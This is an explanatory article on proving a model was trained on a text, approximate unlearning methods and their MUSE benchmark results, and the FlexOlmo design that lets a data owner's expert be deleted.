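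They recommend planting evidence in advance. A publisher could pick one of 1,000 random strings and hide it in an article's web page. A model that wasn't trained on that string would have at most a 1 percent chance of ranking it among the 10 most probable of the 1,000. A statistical watermark in the wording can serve the same purpose. Neither method helps with a book already in circulation, and a developer that strips out hidden text would remove the string.

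For existing books, the best evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces without being given it. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, that the prompt did not supply. Cooper wrote the note after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about a study whose headline figures counted matches of only five words, which can easily occur by chance. For *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and coauthors tested 14 models on 200 books and extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B. But models memorize only some books, so failing to extract one does not show that the developer left it out of the training data.

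## Removing training data: the MUSE tests and the FlexOlmo design

Suppose a publisher establishes that a developer trained a model on its books. Deleting the developer's copies would not change the model's parameters. Each adjustment in training builds on the earlier ones, so nobody can simply subtract one book's contribution afterward. Exact removal requires leaving out the books (the forget set) and retraining the model on everything else (the retain set). Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed approximate methods that alter the existing model instead.

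### How approximate unlearning works

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. In ordinary training, the loss L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each step changes the parameters θ to lower the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Gradient ascent changes the minus sign to a plus and uses only the forget set, so each step makes the model less likely to produce those texts.

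The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point. If a model gives "Potter" a probability of 0.9 after "Harry," the loss on that token is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. A novel also consists mostly of ordinary English, so lowering the probability of its sentences damages abilities the model needs for other tasks.

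To limit the damage from unlearning, researchers commonly either keep training the model on retained text at the same time or penalize it when its predictions on that text drift from the original model's. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a milder variant of gradient ascent whose updates shrink once a text is much less probable than it was under the original model.

Two other methods begin by training a copy of the model further on the forget set, until it overfits. The task-vector method subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model. The Who's Harry Potter method, from Eldan and Russinovich, makes a similar subtraction on the predicted probabilities.

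### The six tests

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with either of two safeguards, plus task vectors and Who's Harry Potter. Shi was a joint first author of the study, which appeared at ICLR 2025.

Three of the tests reflect what a data owner would want. To test verbatim recall, the researchers gave the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compared its continuation with the real one. To test factual recall, they asked questions that GPT-4 had written about the forget set. They scored both by word overlap with the correct text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The third test checks for signs that the model was ever trained on the forget set, since that fact alone can be private, as with hospital records.

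The other three tests reflect what a developer would want. The model should still answer questions about the retain set, and it should handle large forget sets and repeated requests. Requests arrive at different times, and Lee and colleagues note that European data protection law gives a developer 30 days to fulfill each one, so the developer can't save them all for a single round of unlearning.

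To look for signs of past membership, the researchers used Min-K% Prob to compare the forget set with similar texts that the model was never trained on. They reversed the usual direction of AUC. Here it is the chance that a random forget-set text looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one, so a value near 0 means that the forget set still looks very familiar. They then compared the result with that of a model trained without the forget set:

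PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

Suppose the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5. If the unlearned model's AUC is 0.1, PrivLeak is −80 percent, because the model still assigns higher probabilities to the forget set than to texts it never saw. If the unlearned model's AUC is instead 0.9, PrivLeak is +80 percent, because the method has pushed the probabilities of the forgotten texts below those of unseen texts, which makes them just as easy to identify. Lee and colleagues accepted scores between −5 and 5 percent.

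### What MUSE found

The researchers used two collections, News and Books. For News, they randomly divided BBC articles published after August 2023 into forget, retain and unseen sets, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the first two. For Books, the forget set came from the Harry Potter novels and the retain set from a fan wiki about them. They started with a model from Shi's work on in-context pretraining that had not originally been trained on the novels. In each case, the "retrained" model was a copy of the starting model fine-tuned only on the retain set.

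| Collection and model | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | PrivLeak (%) | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News: retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| News: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| News: NPO, with training on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Books: before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
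| Books: retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Books: task vectors | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
| Books: Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

The retrained models show that zero recall is not the goal. A model can guess some words and answers without having read the text.

Gradient ascent removed all recall of the news articles, but it also cut the model's retained-knowledge score from 55.2 to 0 after a single pass through the forget set. It had the best privacy score of the eight methods on News, probably because a model in that state no longer responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar text. On Books, task vectors preserved most of the model's knowledge, but the model could still reproduce the novels almost perfectly.

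After unlearning with NPO, the model had almost stopped reciting the articles but could still answer many questions about them, which shows why MUSE tests verbatim and factual recall separately. As the researchers increased the News forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and their variants lost more of the knowledge they were meant to keep. They also lost more when the researchers split the larger set into four successive requests.

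### How much a MUSE score proves

The privacy test largely avoids the date problem that undermined WikiMIA. The News articles all come from the same period, and random assignment leaves no systematic difference between the forget set and the unseen set. The retrained model's AUC on these two sets was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For Books, both sets consist of text from the Harry Potter series, but Lee and colleagues do not explain how they divided it. Comparing each result with the retrained model's should correct for much of any difference between the two sets.

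Min-K% Prob is also much more reliable in MUSE than on pretraining data. It separated the News forget set from unseen articles almost perfectly before unlearning, because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on those articles five times. The score is therefore meaningful, but the experiment is unlike most real removal requests, which would concern a text that appeared perhaps once among trillions of training tokens. A method that removes recently fine-tuned articles might not work on a book from pretraining.

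The forget and retain sets also overlap in people, phrasing and themes. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports that retained knowledge on News fell from 0.569 to 0.380 and attributes the fall to this overlap, which led its method to misclassify questions about retained articles as questions about forgotten ones. The overlap makes the benchmark harder, but real requests would raise the same difficulty, because a newspaper may withdraw one article about a politician and leave many others in place.

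A good score does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Other researchers have tried to recover it by training the altered model a little further. In one experiment, a model altered to forget hazardous biology answered 29.9 percent of the test questions correctly. After training on five examples from the retain set, it answered 62.4 percent correctly, close to the original model's 64.4 percent, which suggests that unlearning had only hidden the knowledge.

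Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that such tests can teach the model the answers. They trained Phi-1.5 on questions about some of the invented authors in TOFU, a benchmark released after the model. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other TOFU authors, who could not have appeared in its training data. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model guess.

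They found a similar problem with optimized prompts. A 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits of information, and the answers to 55 percent of the roughly 1,300 biology questions take about 1,430 bits to encode, so the prompt could in principle contain those answers. One such prompt raised the score of a Llama model that had not undergone unlearning from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. Accuracy with an optimized prompt also depended on the form of the answer. It was 53.9 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 26.3 percent when the model had to write the answer.

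Feng and colleagues did not run these experiments on MUSE. MUSE uses no extra training or optimized prompts, so their objection to those methods doesn't apply to it. Their point about the form of the answer does apply, because MUSE tests only passage completion and short factual questions. A model could pass and still reveal the same facts in another kind of task.

Newer methods do better on MUSE, though privacy remains difficult. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), *SAUL* (2026) and *RA²* (2026) report these results on Books:

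| Method | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | PrivLeak (%) | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention smoothing | 5.3 | 28.6 | −51.0 | 62.5 |
| SAUL | 0.0 | 0.8 | −16.7 | 48.3 |
| RA² | 12.9 | 26.3 | −58.2 | 56.6 |

Attention smoothing and RA² reduced recall to roughly the retrained model's level or below, and kept much more knowledge than gradient ascent. But their privacy scores stayed close to the −57.5 of the model before unlearning, so Min-K% Prob could still pick out the novels about as easily as before. SAUL came closer on privacy but lost more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. On News, *Nullify* (2026) reports a PrivLeak of −5.2, just outside the range that Lee and colleagues accepted.

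These figures come from separate studies, so small differences between them mean little. To address this problem, *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compares eight methods on ten measures. A good average also does not guarantee that a model has forgotten any particular text, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists guarantees of forgetting among the field's unsolved problems.

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024), Boyi Wei, Shi and colleagues studied the narrower problem of stopping a model from generating copyrighted text. They included unlearning among the possible remedies. This kind of takedown can succeed even if the text's influence remains in the model's parameters, as long as the model does not reproduce the text.

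### FlexOlmo: a separate expert for each data owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make removal easy by keeping each owner's data in its own part of the model. It is a mixture of experts, which has several feedforward networks in each layer and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same feedforward network in each layer. Developers usually choose a mixture of experts for efficiency and train all the experts together on all the data, but in FlexOlmo each data owner trains one expert independently.

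Each data owner starts with a copy of a model trained on public data and adds a second expert, which begins as a duplicate of the public model's feedforward networks. The owner trains only the new expert and its routing information, leaving the public expert and the rest of the model frozen. The owner then shares the trained expert without sharing the data.

Each owner trains a new expert alongside the same frozen public model, which makes the experts more likely to work together even though the owners never communicate. In a test with three new experts, the joined model averaged 46.7 across a range of tasks. When the researchers trained the experts without this coordination, it averaged 38.8, not much better than the public model's 36.9.

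The router also has to work without anyone pooling the data. Each expert i has a list of numbers rᵢ, called its router embedding, which the model compares with the numbers x representing the current token:

score = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

The product rᵢ · x is larger when the two lists point in similar directions. The embedding starts as the average of the numerical representations of a sample of the owner's documents, and training then refines it. The term bᵢ is a small penalty on every expert except the public one. Each of these experts is trained beside only the public model, without other owners' experts, and the penalty keeps it from receiving too many tokens.

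In each layer, the full model sends each token to the four experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, giving higher-scoring experts more weight. A sentence about algebra tends to activate the math expert, often along with the public expert. Joining the experts means stacking their router embeddings into one table. Owners can also identify public texts that resemble their private data, and the developer can use those public texts to fine-tune the router after joining.

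### Performance and the price of separation

Shi and colleagues trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and then seven experts on 50 billion tokens each. The experts covered news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, math and Reddit. Their datasets stood in for private ones, and much of the text was publicly available. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion of them for each token.

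The researchers report an average improvement of 41 percent over the public model on 31 tasks, but the averages in their tables rose by less, from 42.4 to 52.4 (about 24 percent) with all seven experts and from 36.9 to 47.8 (about 30 percent) in the smaller test. Math and code account for about half the increase in the full model. The public model scored only 8.2 on math and 1.1 on code, compared with 48.5 and 17.2 for FlexOlmo. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gain was smaller, from 55.9 to 60.4.

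Comparing FlexOlmo with a mixture of experts trained on all the data together gives a better measure of how much performance is lost by keeping the data separate. In the smaller test, such a model scored 51.5 with the same data as FlexOlmo, which scored 47.8, but took about twice as much computation to train. With equal computation and half the data, it scored 46.3. Keeping the data separate therefore reduced performance, but by less than if the owners had contributed nothing.

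### Removing an expert

To withdraw a dataset, the operator deletes its expert and the matching router embedding. No other expert was trained on that data, so deletion comes close to the effect of retraining without it and takes almost no computation. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at generating news but performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks. The optional router tuning slightly weakens the guarantee that the data's influence is gone, because it adjusts the remaining embeddings while the deleted expert is still in place. A strict guarantee would require skipping that step or repeating it after the deletion.

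Until its owner withdraws it, an expert can leak some of its training data. The researchers took 10,000 documents from the math dataset, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation was 90 percent similar to the original. They extracted 0.1 percent of the documents from the public model, which had not been trained on the math data; 1.6 percent from the math expert alone; and 0.7 percent from the joined model. The math expert had trained on its data three times, so Shi and colleagues consider these rates a likely upper bound for their datasets.

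A rate of 0.7 percent, or 70 documents in 10,000, might be acceptable for math problems but not for medical records. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the parameters. A data owner can apply it without involving the others.

The router embedding may also reveal information about an owner's private documents. *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a competing design, criticizes FlexOlmo for sharing the average representation of those documents. MetaMoE mixes the average with public data before sharing it. However, FlexOlmo continues to adjust the embedding during training, so the released version may differ from the original average. An average also reveals more about a collection's general subject than about any one document.

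The main limitation is that only a whole expert can be removed, not a single document. If a novelist asks a publisher to withdraw her book, the publisher must either give up its expert or train a new one without the book. Training an expert on 50 billion tokens takes far less compute than repeating the public model's trillion, but it is still a lot for one request. Removing the expert also doesn't affect what the public model learned, including from any quotations of the novel in its own training data.

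### Whether experts really separate

Removing an expert withdraws its training data, but the model may keep some of the related ability. For example, the public model still has some knowledge of current events without the news expert. Later studies examined how cleanly abilities are divided among experts, mostly in models trained jointly on mixed data.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model usually do not divide cleanly by domain. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested six groups of experts in one large model by switching them off, and found that only the Arabic group was a separate module. The math and code groups were entangled. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found that a standard mixture of experts lost about 10 percentage points on academic tests when they kept only the most relevant quarter of its experts. Their alternative, which makes all the tokens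 in a document choose from a shared pool of experts during training, lost only about 1 point in the same test.

Bhagia and Min both worked on FlexOlmo, but they and Wang criticize its fixed domains as too restrictive. Domain labels can be ambiguous, and assigning data to domains can limit the model's performance. EMO instead lets the groups emerge during training. That suits someone who wants a smaller model for math, but no expert corresponds to one owner's data, so EMO lacks the feature that matters most to a data owner.

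Another approach is to move knowledge into removable experts after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) did this with hazardous biology in a Qwen3.5 model. Removing the experts cut accuracy on questions about the subject from 80.8 to 32.4 percent, while MMLU fell only from 80.1 to 77.2. Developers may therefore be able to make existing models more modular, but a low score on a test of one subject is weaker evidence of removal than knowing that the remaining parameters were never trained on the data.

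FlexOlmo's use outside research is hard to confirm. Shi says on her homepage that the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of American cancer centers, is applying the framework. Ai2 is one of the alliance's supporters. However, Fred Hutch (2026), a member of the alliance, described its eight pilot projects in March without mentioning FlexOlmo. It named a different Ai2 tool, the data analysis assistant DataVoyager. The platform it described uses federated learning, in which each center trains a shared model on its own patients' data and a central system repeatedly merges the results. Like FlexOlmo, this keeps records inside each hospital, but it merges the centers' contributions into one set of parameters, so a center that later left could not withdraw its part by deleting an expert.
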